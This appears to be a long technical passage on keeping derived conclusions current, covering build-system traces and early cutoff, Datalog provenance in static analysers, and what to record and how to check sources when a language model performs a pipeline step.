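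| System | What it stores between runs | Can a task discover inputs as it runs? | Early cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make | File modification times | No | No |
| Excel | A "changed" mark for each cell and the last order of calculation | Yes | No |
| Shake | The previous dependency graph | Yes | Yes |
| Bazel | A shared cache and a history of commands | In some built-in rules | Yes |

*Early cutoff* means stopping when a re-run task gives the same result as before. In Mokhov and colleagues' example, a programmer adds a comment to a source file, so the system compiles the file again. Comments don't affect the compiled code, so the new output is identical to the old one, and the system skips every later task that uses only that output.

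To decide what to recompute, a build system needs a record of the previous run. Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones (2020) call one such record a *verifying trace*. It stores a hash (a short code computed from an item's content) of the result and of each input. Different contents almost never have the same hash, so the system can detect a change without keeping the old content.

Suppose one task reads the lab report and the certificate and writes the verdict c1, and another reads c1 and the parts list and writes c2. When the laboratory withdraws its report, the first task's inputs no longer match its trace, so the system runs it again. The task now relies on the certificate and again writes "batch 7 is sound", so c1's hash stays the same. The trace for c2 lists only c1 and the parts list, and neither has changed, so the system doesn't rerun the second task. c2 might be one of hundreds of conclusions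 that use c1, and the system can skip them all.

Early cutoff works here only if the verdict doesn't include its reasons. If the task had written "sound, according to the lab report", it would now write "sound, according to the certificate", and the system would rerun everything downstream. A pipeline should therefore store a conclusion separately from its provenance. The explanation of c2 has still changed, because c2 has lost one of its two sets of grounds. An explanation generated from the current links will be correct, but one saved as text beside c2 will still cite the withdrawn report.

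An unchanged intermediate result also doesn't justify stopping if something else has changed. Yang, Chajed and Reps (2026), in *Fixing the Fixpoint*, found this error in a stopping test proposed for DBSP, a theory of incremental computation. In their example, a system tracks which points in a network can reach each other. The original links run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4, so point 1 can reach point 4 in three steps. An update removes these links and adds new ones, from 1 to 5 and on to 3, and from 2 to 6 and on to 4. The update doesn't change which pairs are two steps apart, 1–3 and 2–4. A system that stops at the first round without a change would therefore stop here, before the third round, where it would have found that point 1 can no longer reach point 4.

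The third round combines the two-step pairs with the individual links, and the links have changed. A build system would detect this because it checks every input of a task before skipping it. Yang and colleagues proved that a stricter test, which lets the computation stop only when its whole internal state has stopped changing, never stops it too early. They based the test on the approach of Feldera, a working system for incremental queries.

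### Which inputs belong in the trace?

A task may not need the same inputs on every run. For example, the task for c1 could read the lab report first and open the certificate only if the report is missing. If the report is present on the first run, the trace lists only the report. Omitting the certificate is safe because a change to it can't affect the verdict while the task finds a valid report. When the report disappears, the task runs again, opens the certificate and adds it to the trace.

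Under r5, the trace for c2 also has to include the search for recall notices. One option is to treat the complete list of recalls as an input with its own hash. A new notice about any pump will then make the task run again. For pumps that the notice doesn't mention, the task will give the same verdict, and early cutoff will stop the recomputation there.

Excel can't always determine a formula's inputs in advance. Its INDIRECT function takes the name of a cell as text, which another formula may produce, and returns that cell's value. Excel recalculates any formula containing INDIRECT, even if the relevant cell hasn't changed. Mokhov and colleagues point out that overestimating dependencies in this way is safe. An unnecessary dependency causes extra work, but a missing one can leave a wrong result in place with no sign that it is out of date.

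The trace should also include the rule. Excel recalculates a cell when someone edits its formula, but most build systems track only the inputs and earlier results, so after changing a task, the programmer often has to start a full rebuild by hand. A pipeline that didn't track its rules would likewise keep every conclusion drawn under r2 after the company had rewritten r2 to require a signed certificate.

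Some systems store the result itself along with the hashes, a record that Mokhov and colleagues call a *constructive trace*. Bazel uses this approach to let engineers download the results of tasks that a teammate has already run on the same inputs. Stored results also help when a change is temporary. If the laboratory withdraws its report on Monday and reinstates it on Tuesday, the system can reuse the result from before the withdrawal. A system that keeps only the latest trace for each task would have to run the task again.

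### Recomputing on request

A system can also put off recomputation until somebody needs the result. Adapton, a programming library that Hammer and colleagues introduced in 2014, works this way. When an input changes, Adapton only marks the results that depend on it as possibly out of date. When a program later requests a result, Adapton checks the marked results that the requested one depends on. It re-runs a step only if one of the step's inputs has changed, and otherwise removes the mark.

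If the laboratory amends its report five times in a week and an engineer asks about pump P on Friday, Adapton runs the step for c1 once. If batch 7 is still sound, it doesn't run the step for c2. Excel also marks everything downstream of a change, but then recalculates every marked cell, so it can't benefit from early cutoff.

Marking a result in this way invalidates it until the later check confirms or repairs it. Meanwhile, someone who reads the stored verdict without going through the system may see "acceptable" without the mark. Waiting for requests also works poorly for safety alerts, because nobody learns that a pump has become unacceptable until someone asks about it. A manufacturer might recompute verdicts on installed pumps immediately and leave the rest until someone requests them.

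The order of recomputation matters regardless of when it happens. In a spreadsheet from Mokhov and colleagues, cells A1 and A2 contain 10 and 20, B1 adds them, and B2 doubles B1. If B1 still holds an old value of 20 when the program calculates B2, the result is 40 instead of 60. A build system avoids this by updating each task's inputs before running the task.

### When is the updated result correct?

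Mokhov and colleagues define a build as correct if it leaves the original inputs unchanged and if rerunning any task on the final stored values would give the value already stored for that task. An incremental update is therefore correct if its results are indistinguishable from those of a full recomputation.

This requires a complete list of dependencies, including the rules and any searches that found nothing. Most build systems also require a dependency graph without loops. Rule r6 would create a loop, because c1 would have to be ready before c2 and c2 before c1. Datalog systems allow such loops.

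The steps must also be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. Otherwise, matching hashes show that the inputs haven't changed, but not that another run would give the stored answer. Some compilers are nondeterministic, and a build system may then store several acceptable results for the same inputs. A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt.

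Early cutoff needs a test of whether two results are equal. Comparing hashes is the strictest test, and it treats "batch 7 is sound" and "batch 7 passed" as different even if every later step would handle them identically. Shake lets programmers define their own test, which can ignore differences in wording or layout. But if the test ignores too much and treats "sound" and "sound below 200 °C" as equal, the system will keep its approval of a pump that runs at 300 °C.

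## What does static program analysis teach about explaining and re-checking results?

Static program analysis derives facts about a program without running it. Compilers use it to find code they can make faster, and security tools use it to find faults before the program is used. Many analysers are written in Datalog, the logic language used for the pump's rules. A single run can derive tens of millions of facts, so developers have had to find efficient ways to explain results and to update them when the code changes.

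### From source code to an alarm

Programs often crash because they try to use a variable that holds *null*, a marker for "no value". This one prints the grade of a steel batch, and it crashes at line 5 if the laboratory hasn't replied:

```
1  report = null
2  if lab_has_replied():
3      report = fetch_report()
4  copy = report
5  print(copy.grade)
```

An analyser first turns the code into base facts, which correspond to a pipeline's observations, and then applies its rules to them:

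```
set_null(report, 1).
copied(copy, report, 4).
used(copy, 5).

n1:  may_be_null(V) :- set_null(V, Line).
n2:  may_be_null(V) :- copied(V, W, Line), may_be_null(W).
n3:  alarm(V, Line) :- used(V, Line), may_be_null(V).
```

The rules produce an alarm for line 5, and its derivation tree explains why:

```
alarm(copy, 5)                      by n3
    used(copy, 5)                   base fact
    may_be_null(copy)               by n2
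        copied(copy, report, 4)     base fact
        may_be_null(report)         by n1
            set_null(report, 1)     base fact
```

Line 1 sets `report` to null, line 4 copies it, and line 5 uses the copy. A programmer could prevent the crash at any of these three lines.

### Why analysers flag too much

Suppose the programmer adds a line after line 3 that replaces a null report with a blank one. The program can no longer crash, but the alarm remains, because line 1 still sets `report` to null and the rules don't account for the order in which lines run. A more detailed analyser could track the order and drop this alarm, but no analyser can avoid every mistake. *Provenance, Incremental Evaluation, and Debugging in Datalog* (Zhao, 2022) traces this limit to the halting problem, which is that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Checking exactly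 what a program does on all possible inputs is impossible for the same reason.

Analysers therefore work with approximations that cover every case. For example, an analyser might record only whether each number is positive, negative or zero. The sum of two positive numbers is positive, but the sum of a positive and a negative number could have any sign, so the analyser records it as unknown. In this field, an analysis is called *sound* if it never misses a possible fault, even if it sometimes warns of faults that can't happen.

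Soundness matters most when a conclusion depends on something being absent. One of Zhao's rules labels a variable safe if the analysis has found no way for it to be null. That label is wrong if the analysis missed a real way, whereas including an impossible one only leaves a safe variable unlabeled.

*Program slicing*, which Mark Weiser introduced around 1980, applies the same policy to dependencies. The programmer picks a value at some point in the code, and the slicer returns every statement that could affect it. For `copy` at line 5 of the original program, the slice contains lines 1 to 4. Line 2 doesn't mention either variable, but it determines whether line 3 runs. The alarm's derivation tree omits line 2 because no rule used it. The slice is closer to a dependency set than the tree, which gives the grounds for the alarm. A slicer can also work forwards from an edited line to list everything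 the edit could affect.

Slices include too much for the same reason that analysers raise false alarms. If a program calculates as it runs which position in a list to write to and which to read from, the slicer often can't tell whether the two positions are the same, so it has to assume they might be. A related technique, *taint tracking*, labels data from a chosen source, such as a web form, and passes the label on to whatever the program computes from that data.

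### Storing explanations for millions of facts

The simplest way to keep derivation trees is to store, with each derived fact, the facts directly below it. In a small test with 2,000 facts, this multiplied memory use by up to 100. *Provenance for Large-scale Datalog* (Zhao, Subotić and Scholz, 2019) introduces a more compact method for Soufflé, an open-source Datalog engine. It stores only two numbers with each derived fact: the number of the rule that produced it and the height of its shortest derivation tree.

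A base fact has height 0, and a derived fact is one level higher than the highest fact it was derived from. In the null example, `may_be_null(report)` has height 1, `may_be_null(copy)` has height 2 and the alarm has height 3. If the engine later finds a shorter derivation of a fact, it overwrites both numbers.

When a programmer asks about the alarm, the system looks up rule n3 and searches for stored facts that fit its conditions and have a height below 3. It finds `used(copy, 5)` and `may_be_null(copy)`, and it can explain the second in the same way. Each step leads to facts with a lower height, so an explanation can't be circular, even if another line copies `copy` back into `report`.

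Zhao and colleagues measured the overhead on Doop, a set of rules for finding which objects each variable in a Java program may refer to. Zhao's thesis adds results for Ddisasm, a tool that recovers readable code from compiled programs.

| | Doop | Ddisasm |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | about 850 | 1,020 |
| Derived facts per program | up to 26 million | up to 285 million |
| Average running time, compared with no provenance | 1.27 times | 1.39 times |
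| Average memory, compared with no provenance | 1.45 times | 2.6 times |
| Worst running time | 1.40 times | 2.2 times |
| Worst memory | 1.52 times | 3.37 times |

In the worst Ddisasm case, memory use rose from about 24 to 82 gigabytes. Most of Ddisasm's extra memory goes to indexes that speed up the backward search rather than to the two stored numbers.

Some of the Doop trees are more than 300 levels high, and the top 20 levels alone can contain over 15,000 facts. Nobody could read a whole tree of that size, so a programmer opens a few levels at a time and follows the branch that looks wrong. The system rebuilds each fact's explanation in under a millisecond on average. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a typo removes a condition from a rule, and the analysis wrongly reports that two variables may refer to the same object. The programmer finds the faulty rule after opening two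 fragments of two levels each.

The system can also help explain why a fact is missing. The programmer chooses a rule that could have produced the fact and fills in the values. The system then marks which conditions hold and which fail. *Programming with High-Level Abstractions* (2024) lists both kinds of explanation among Soufflé's debugging features.

However, the two numbers describe only one derivation. The pump example has two equally short derivations of c1, and Soufflé would keep the rule number of whichever it found first. The resulting explanation would be correct, but it wouldn't show that c1 can still be derived without the lab report. Zhao and colleagues suggest storing the heights of several of the shortest trees, but leave this to future work.

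### Re-checking only what a code change affects

Programmers change code many times a day, and most changes are small. *VeriFly* (2021), a tool that checks a program while its author edits it, stores a dependency graph and uses it to find which results to delete or recompute. How much recomputation this avoids depends on how far the effects of a change spread.

*Incrementalizing Production CodeQL Analyses* (Szabó, 2023) studied incremental analysis at GitHub, whose CodeQL analyser warns programmers about security faults in changes they propose. At the time, CodeQL analysed the whole program after every change, which took about six minutes for one program of 10,000 lines.

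Szabó first measured how much of the result each change affected, using 1,000 successive changes to an online-shop program called Spree. The program had about 217 million derived facts on average, and nearly all of them appeared to change every time. This happened because CodeQL numbered the parts of a program consecutively, so adding one part shifted the numbers of all the later ones. Szabó switched to identifiers based on each part's place in the structure of its file, and made CodeQL reuse the identifiers of values it creates during analysis. After that, changes of up to 1,000 lines altered no more than about 5% of the derived facts. A language-model pipeline that numbers the passages of a document in order would have the same problem, since a new opening paragraph would make every later passage look different.

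Szabó then built a prototype that updated its earlier results, and tested it on two smaller programs. Updates took about 15 seconds or less, but the first run took over an hour and the prototype needed more than 70 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary CodeQL took about a minute to analyse either program from scratch. A second version of the prototype stored fewer intermediate results, which cut the first run to 15 minutes and memory use to about 22 gigabytes. Its updates were slower, though still under a minute.

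GitHub has since added incremental analysis to its product. The analysis builds a database for the changed code and combines it with a saved database for the whole program. In more than 100,000 repositories, GitHub (2026) found that scans that used to take over seven minutes sped up by an average of 70% for JavaScript and Python but 8% for C#. GitHub later reported 46% for C and C++ and 25% for Go.

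Updating results instead of recomputing them can save much more time when the change is very small. In *FlowLog*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed one base fact from a Doop analysis with about five million derived facts of the main type. Only one of those derived facts depended on the removed fact, and the update took 7 milliseconds, compared with 2.23 seconds for a full run.

Zhao's thesis shows how quickly this advantage can disappear as updates grow. Zhao removed and restored randomly chosen base facts in a Doop analysis with 11 million of them. With 10 facts, every incremental method finished within two seconds. With 100, some updates took a few seconds and others took more than 5,000. With 400 or more, every incremental method was slower than rerunning the whole analysis. The number of changed results was a poor predictor of update time. The fastest 100-fact update changed 22,347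 derived facts, while the slowest changed 140. Zhao acknowledges that random deletions may not resemble real edits.

Zhao's solution is to start an update and abandon it if it takes more than 20% of the last full run's time. On a mixture of small and large Doop updates, this took 245 seconds in total, compared with 304 for rerunning everything each time. On two other tasks, rerunning everything was still faster.

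Some tools save effort by reporting less. GitHub offers a setting that reports only alerts in lines the programmer added or changed. Suppose the programmer changes line 1 of the example to assign null instead of a blank report. The fault appears at line 5, which hasn't changed, so a tool with this filter would omit it. Programmers may accept the risk of missing faults because false alarms take up their time. Szabó cites a survey by Christakis and Bird in which 77% of developers wanted to be able to limit an analysis to changed code.

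### What changes when the rule is a prompt?

A language-model pipeline can copy much of this design by storing observations separately from rules, showing derivation trees a few levels at a time, and letting its designers choose how cautiously to re-check results. A manufacturer would probably rather re-check a hundred good pumps than miss a bad one. For a chatbot that suggests restaurants, it may be better to miss a few outdated suggestions than to re-check them all.

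The main difference from a language-model pipeline is that an analyser's rules are written out in full. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), a study of how security analysers perform on a decade of C and C++ code, compared the rule lists in different CodeQL releases. The 2024 list included a rule for "use after free", a fault in which a program uses memory it has already given up, but the 2021 list did not, so a clean result from 2021 is no evidence that this fault was absent. Engineers can also compare two versions of a prompt, but a prompt such as "decide whether this batch is acceptable" doesn't list the conditions the model will apply, and a new version of the model may apply different ones for the same prompt.

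Soufflé's compact record depends on those conditions. Soufflé can store a rule number and find the inputs later because n3 specifies which facts it needs. A prompt's number wouldn't show which of four documents led the model to its answer, so this method fails for prompts, as reverse queries do. A missing conclusion is also harder to explain, because there is no list of rules that could have produced it.

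The rules also help an analyser avoid unnecessary re-checks, because it can ignore changes to facts that no rule mentions. But to catch every conclusion that a change might affect, a language-model pipeline has to flag a conclusion whenever any document the model received changes.

Flagging too many conclusions for re-checking is also riskier with a model, because an unnecessary re-check could replace a correct conclusion with a wrong one. An analyser is deterministic, so the same re-check would only waste time. Some pipelines reduce this risk by using the model only to extract facts from documents and a rule engine to draw the conclusions. Each conclusion then follows from written rules and has a derivation tree, but the extracted facts are only as reliable as the model's reading of the documents.

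## What must be recorded when a language model performs the step?

A Datalog rule and its inputs are enough to reproduce the rule's conclusion, but a language model's answer depends on the full text sent to the model, the model version and the settings. The software assembles that text from the prompt, the documents, any tool results and the earlier conversation. If a search chose the documents, the answer also depends on the query and on what the index contained at the time.

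### A record for one step

Suppose a language model applies r3 to pump P. The software searches the company's documents for "pump P", takes the two best matches, adds the stored conclusion c1 and asks whether the pump is acceptable. The search returns the parts list and the memo about delivery dates. A usable record of the step would look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:15 |
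| Rule | Prompt for r3, version 2, with its full text |
| Model | The provider's dated name for one version, not the general product name |
| Settings | Temperature 0, random seed 17 |
| Search | Query "pump P", two best matches, index as it stood at 10:14 |
| Inputs, in order | c1, o3 (parts list), o4 (memo) |
| Answer | "Pump P is acceptable", word for word |

A model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one according to probabilities. *Temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software should always take the most probable token. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) advises programmers to set the temperature explicitly, because the default differs between providers and may change.

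A setting in the request may also have no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam, using software that requested temperature zero on every call. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models don't support the setting, but a request that included it still returned a normal answer. A record copied from the request would therefore list a temperature that the model never used.

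*TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027), a proposal for a database of agents' activity, includes the versions of the available tools in a similar list. Zheng and Yang also point out that long-running agents often replace earlier messages with a summary to save space. If an agent then breaks a rule that the summary left out, an investigator needs both the summary and the messages it replaced. The record should therefore treat the summary like any other derived result. Successive calls repeat much of the same text, so a system can save space by storing each item once and referring to it.

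### Read set and dependency set

The read set of this step contains the prompt, c1, the parts list and the memo. If the model would have given the same verdict without the memo, the memo is in the read set but not in the dependency set. Rerunning the step after someone corrects a delivery date in the memo would then be wasted work. Only a further test, such as running the step without the memo, can show whether the memo affected the verdict.

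The read set also omits some dependencies. On 10 March, a recall notice for pump P arrives. It didn't exist when the step ran, so no list of the step's inputs contains it, and a system that monitors only the read set would keep c2. But the same search would now return the notice, and the model would probably reject the pump, so the notice belongs to the dependency set.

The software can use the search field to detect this. When documents are added, it can repeat the query and compare the new results with the recorded ones. It should also check whether any documents have dropped out, because this search returns only two documents and the notice might displace the parts list, which the model needs.

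All this assumes that the step includes a search that can find the notice. If the software always gave the model the same three items, the model would never receive the recall, and rerunning the step would leave the conclusion wrong even though the dependency set was accurate. Similarly, in the first section's example, a search for the library's name could have missed the advisory, which named only the revoked key. In their work on Tether, Wang and colleagues observe that the evidence for a dependency is usually in view when the agent reaches a verdict but long out of view when the failure is announced, so Tether records the links when it stores the verdict.

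### Standard vocabularies for the record

W3C's provenance standard, PROV, sorts the contents of a record into three classes. An *entity* is a thing, such as a document or a conclusion. An *activity* is something that happens, such as a model call. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program responsible for an activity, so the word covers more than AI agents. In PROV's terms, the call about pump P *used* c1, o3 and o4 and *generated* c2. The responsible agent might be the manufacturer's engineering department.

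OpenTelemetry, an open specification for monitoring software, describes a run as a *trace* made up of *spans*. Each span records one operation's start and end times and a link to the operation that started it. The trace for pump P would have one span for the whole step, containing spans for the search and the model call. An engineer could see which operation failed or took too long, but not which document affected the answer. Even the grouping can be hard to recover from generic logs. According to Zheng and Yang, calls in the same task may be hours or days apart, and without shared identifiers the software has to infer which ones go together.

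*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C standard to AI agents. It adds the AI agent as a kind of PROV agent and treats each tool run and each call to a language model as an activity. A call uses a prompt and a model, and generates a response. The model's entry includes its name, provider and temperature. To capture this, a programmer marks each tool with one line of code and wraps the language model in recording software.

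The provenance model is meant for AI agents in general, and the example is a workflow under development for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each printed layer, sensors report on the part, a physics model predicts the effects of several control options, and another program scores them. A language model, GPT-4o, then picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, and a print can run to thousands of layers, so one bad choice can affect many later ones. An engineer can use the graph to retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision, trace bad data back to its source, and list the results that came after it.

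Souza and colleagues demonstrated these queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live link from the sensors to the simulation was unfinished. Their evaluation, which they call preliminary, shows that the queries can be run but does not measure how often the answers are right. One query asks how a decision influenced later steps, which the system answers by following the "used" and "generated" links forwards. The result includes every later step that had the decision in its read set, directly or through other steps, even if the decision did not affect that step.

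### Nine relations and three kinds of link

The survey of agent provenance by Wang and colleagues separates these meanings into nine relations, grouped in four families by the evidence needed to establish each one. Semantic support requires comparing two pieces of content. Content derivation requires checking whether one piece was transformed into the other. Causal dependence usually requires changing something and running the step again. Procedural dependence can mostly be read from the software's log.

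| Family | Relation | Example | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | The lab report is enough reason to accept that batch 7 is sound | Inferred or declared |
| | Contradict | A second laboratory reports that batch 7 failed | Inferred or declared |
| | Invalidate | A recall notice means that nobody may rely on c2 any longer | Inferred or declared |
| Content derivation | Derive | A model condenses the lab report into "batch 7 is sound" | Inferred or declared |
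| Causal dependence | Trigger | The arrival of the lab report causes the check on batch 7 to run | Logged or inferred |
| | Depend on | Without the memo, the check on pump P would have come out differently | Inferred |
| Procedural dependence | Use | The software gives the model the parts list | Logged |
| | Generate | The model call produces c2 | Logged |
| | Update | A new verdict on pump P replaces the old one in the same place | Logged or inferred |

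The software records a *logged* link ("instrumented" in the survey) as the step runs. A person, a judge model or a test works out an *inferred* link afterwards. The model reports a *declared* link, for example by citing a document. Declared links are the weakest, because a model can cite a passage that it didn't use or that doesn't support the claim. A model's written account of its reasoning is also a declaration, including "the reasoning behind the decision" that Souza and colleagues' system retrieves.

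Keeping the kinds of link separate makes some errors easy to define. If a model cites the memo as grounds for accepting the pump, it declares a support link, but a reader who checks the memo will find no support, so this is a citation error. If the parts list supports the conclusion and the model doesn't cite it, there is an attribution gap.

Even a log of every token would not show whether the memo changed the answer or whether the lab report is sufficient evidence. For an agent whose actions an auditor must later explain, Wang and colleagues recommend logging at the level of steps and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay steps and on an agreed procedure for judging support.

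The survey also describes how to reduce the full graph to a view for readers who care only about evidence. The reduction first uses the causal and procedural links to find items whose content could have reached a claim but whose support for it nobody has judged, then drops those links. In the pump's record, the call used the memo and generated c2, so the memo becomes a "support candidate" for c2 until someone reads it and rules it out. The survey's worked example starts with 20 links, keeps seven, discards 13 and adds four candidates. One of the four indicates that a discredited memory may have reached the final answer.

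Each of the nine relations joins only two items. Like plain arrows, they can't show whether a conclusion needs all of its inputs or only one, so a pipeline that uses them for invalidation has to store that information separately.

### What the survey found in existing work

Wang and colleagues applied their categories to 71 works, including 26 benchmarks or datasets. No benchmark covered the whole chain from evidence and tool results, through memory, to answers and repairs, and none scored whether a system could repair its results after a fault. Each benchmark that supplied correct answers for provenance relations covered only one kind: citation tests label support, security tests label the influence of untrusted sources, and debugging tests label the step responsible for a failure. The memory systems all kept some record of what they wrote and retrieved, but none fully handled conflicts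 between memories or checked them against evidence.

The survey states several limits on these findings. It started from 15 works and followed citations, so its tables may omit existing systems. Seventeen of the 71 works are preprints without peer review, many of them about monitoring and security, where the survey reports its sharpest gaps. Its authors agreed on the ratings among themselves, without an independent second rater. They also gave each group of benchmarks the rating of its best member, so a typical member may cover less.

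There is also no agreed way to score a provenance graph, because one run can have several defensible graphs. Two careful annotators may disagree about whether an unnecessary document counts as a dependency. One proposal in the survey is to score against the smallest graph that explains the output, in which every link is necessary. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this discards any grounds a result has beyond those it needs. For c1, the smallest graph would omit either the lab report or the certificate, and an engineer would need the omitted link if the other document were withdrawn.

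### Why running the step again may give a different answer

A build system can check a stored result by repeating the task, but a language model may give a different answer even if nothing in the record has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts on two small, older models at temperature zero. GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%.

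Some of this variation is harmless rewording, but the substance can change too. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) asked models to identify the buggy lines in a program. The researchers sent each case 13 times at temperature zero and converted the answers to a standard form, but repeated calls still didn't always return the same lines.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the variation to how servers share their processors. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on who else is using the service. The processor adds long lists of numbers and groups the additions differently for different batch sizes. Computers round after each addition, so the grouping can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down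 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The real differences are far smaller, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, even a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses. The model then continues from a different word, and the two answers diverge. Another customer's traffic can therefore change a verdict on pump P, and no manufacturer can record that traffic.

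### What repeatable answers cost

Server software can avoid the problem by grouping the additions the same way whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published routines for this in September 2025. The routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small open model, but cut the amount of text the server could produce by about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced the loss to about 34%.

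Making one request's output repeatable can slow down every request on the same server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens a second. When an eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower routines, and the server produced only about 415 tokens a second. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly reserve repeatable output for debugging and verification. Its method generates text at normal speed, then, only for requests that need repeatable output, checks the text and redoes any part that differs.

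CoRun instead keeps the batch size fixed, because Zhao and colleagues observed that most standard fast routines then give the same result for a request wherever it sits in the batch. It reads each prompt separately, then pads every batch to the fixed size with dummy requests. In one test with 32 requests, a single step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the fixed-grouping routines and 32.6 with CoRun. Over several workloads, CoRun produced between 15% and 324% more text than those routines in the same time.

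Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical answers only when the model weights, settings, hardware, software and division of work among processors are all the same. A manufacturer that runs an open model on its own machines can meet these conditions if it records them and keeps the old equipment and software, but a customer of a hosted model controls almost none of them.

### Models that change behind a fixed name

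The customer may not know which model answered. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose. All nine offered dated or versioned model names. Five documented names that stay fixed to one version, and two published a central list of the versions their general names currently point to. DeepSeek has offered the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the model. No provider published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents. One researcher scored the providers from public documents and ordinary access, and the co-author audited the evidence.

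A dated model name doesn't fully identify what ran, because providers can also change the hidden instructions, safety filters or routing around a model. In the terms of the earlier sections, the rule consists of the prompt and everything the provider runs under the model's name. An unannounced update therefore replaces the rule but leaves its token unchanged.

Customers can check for such changes themselves. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted model services every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token and the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary from call to call, so the test compares averages over many calls. It flagged nine likely changes among 14 services from the provider Fireworks and 11 among 71 from Chutes. At GPT-4.1's prices, the hourly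 check would cost about 14 cents a year.

The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also needs the probabilities, which only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that works without them by searching for prompts on which even a tiny change in the model shifts the answers. A pipeline could run either check daily and store the results with its records, so that an engineer could see whether the model had probably changed between two verdicts.

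A single changed answer is much weaker evidence that the provider changed something. In a small manual trial reported in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs could have had the same effect.

For these reasons, the record has to contain the answer itself. Nobody can count on recovering it later by sending the same prompt again.

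### When are two answers the same?

Changes in wording also defeat early cutoff if the pipeline compares hashes. Suppose the laboratory corrects a spelling mistake in its report and the pipeline checks batch 7 again. The old answer was "batch 7 is sound" and the new one is "the steel in batch 7 passed". The hashes differ, so the pipeline re-runs the verdict on every pump that contains the steel. Each of those steps may also return new wording, or even a new verdict, so the re-runs can spread through the whole graph.

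Measuring how many words two answers share doesn't solve this. A common score divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. The two answers above share two of eight words, so they score 0.25. "Batch 7 is sound" and "batch 7 is not sound" contradict each other but share four of five words, so they score 0.8.

The simplest remedy is to make the model choose from a fixed list, such as "sound", "not sound" and "unclear", and to store its explanation separately. The pipeline can then compare verdicts exactly. For one repeated exam question in *Wrong and More Confident*, the model's working differed token by token, but the final value was the same both times. A fixed list works only when the possible answers are known in advance, however, and the chosen answer can leave out a condition that a later step needs, such as a temperature limit.

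For free text, an automated pipeline will usually need another language model to judge whether two answers mean the same. That judgement is also a derived result, with its own prompt and model version, and it can be wrong. Zheng and Yang propose storing the judge model, the criterion and the evidence with each judgement, so that a system can find which judgements to repeat when the judge or the criterion changes.

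Small differences that the judge accepts can add up. A judge might accept "sound up to 290 °C" as equivalent to "sound up to 300 °C", and after the next re-run accept 280 as equivalent to 290. If the pipeline compares each answer only with the one before it, the limit can fall a long way without triggering a new verdict on a pump that runs at 300 °C. The pipeline should instead compare each new answer with the text that the later steps read, which it can do only if the record includes that text.

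## How can one find out which inputs a model's answer rests on?

The log of a model call lists everything the model received, but doesn't show which of those items the answer depends on. To narrow the list, engineers commonly ask the model to name its sources, rank the inputs by their similarity to the answer, or remove inputs and run the step again. The first method gives declared links, and the other two give inferred ones.

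### Asking the model for its sources

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) tested whether models can identify the sentences their own answers are based on. The test used 500 questions on each of five document collections, including scientific papers, legal contracts and medical texts. A model first answered a question from the whole document. It then received the question, its answer and the document with numbered sentences, and listed the sentences that had contributed to the answer. If the list was complete, the model should have reached the same answer from those sentences alone. This happened in about 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash.

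Newer models are better at quoting, but their quotes often leave out part of the evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections of four clinical guidelines. They told the models to put a word-for-word quote after every clinical claim. Software checked whether each quote appeared in the guideline, and a judge model assessed whether the quotes supported every detail of the claim. The judge model then searched the same sections for evidence the quotes had left out.

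| Model | Claims with an accurate quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Fully supported after the extra search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The passage it quoted recommended aspirin but didn't mention the week. In most such cases, the extra search found the evidence in the text the model had read, so the gap was in attribution. Claude's low score is partly due to its longer sentences, but GPT-5.4 still scored higher on sentences of similar length. The judge model agreed closely with two of the paper's authors, who labelled 70 cases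 without seeing its verdicts. The test was fairly easy because another model had written the questions from the guidelines.

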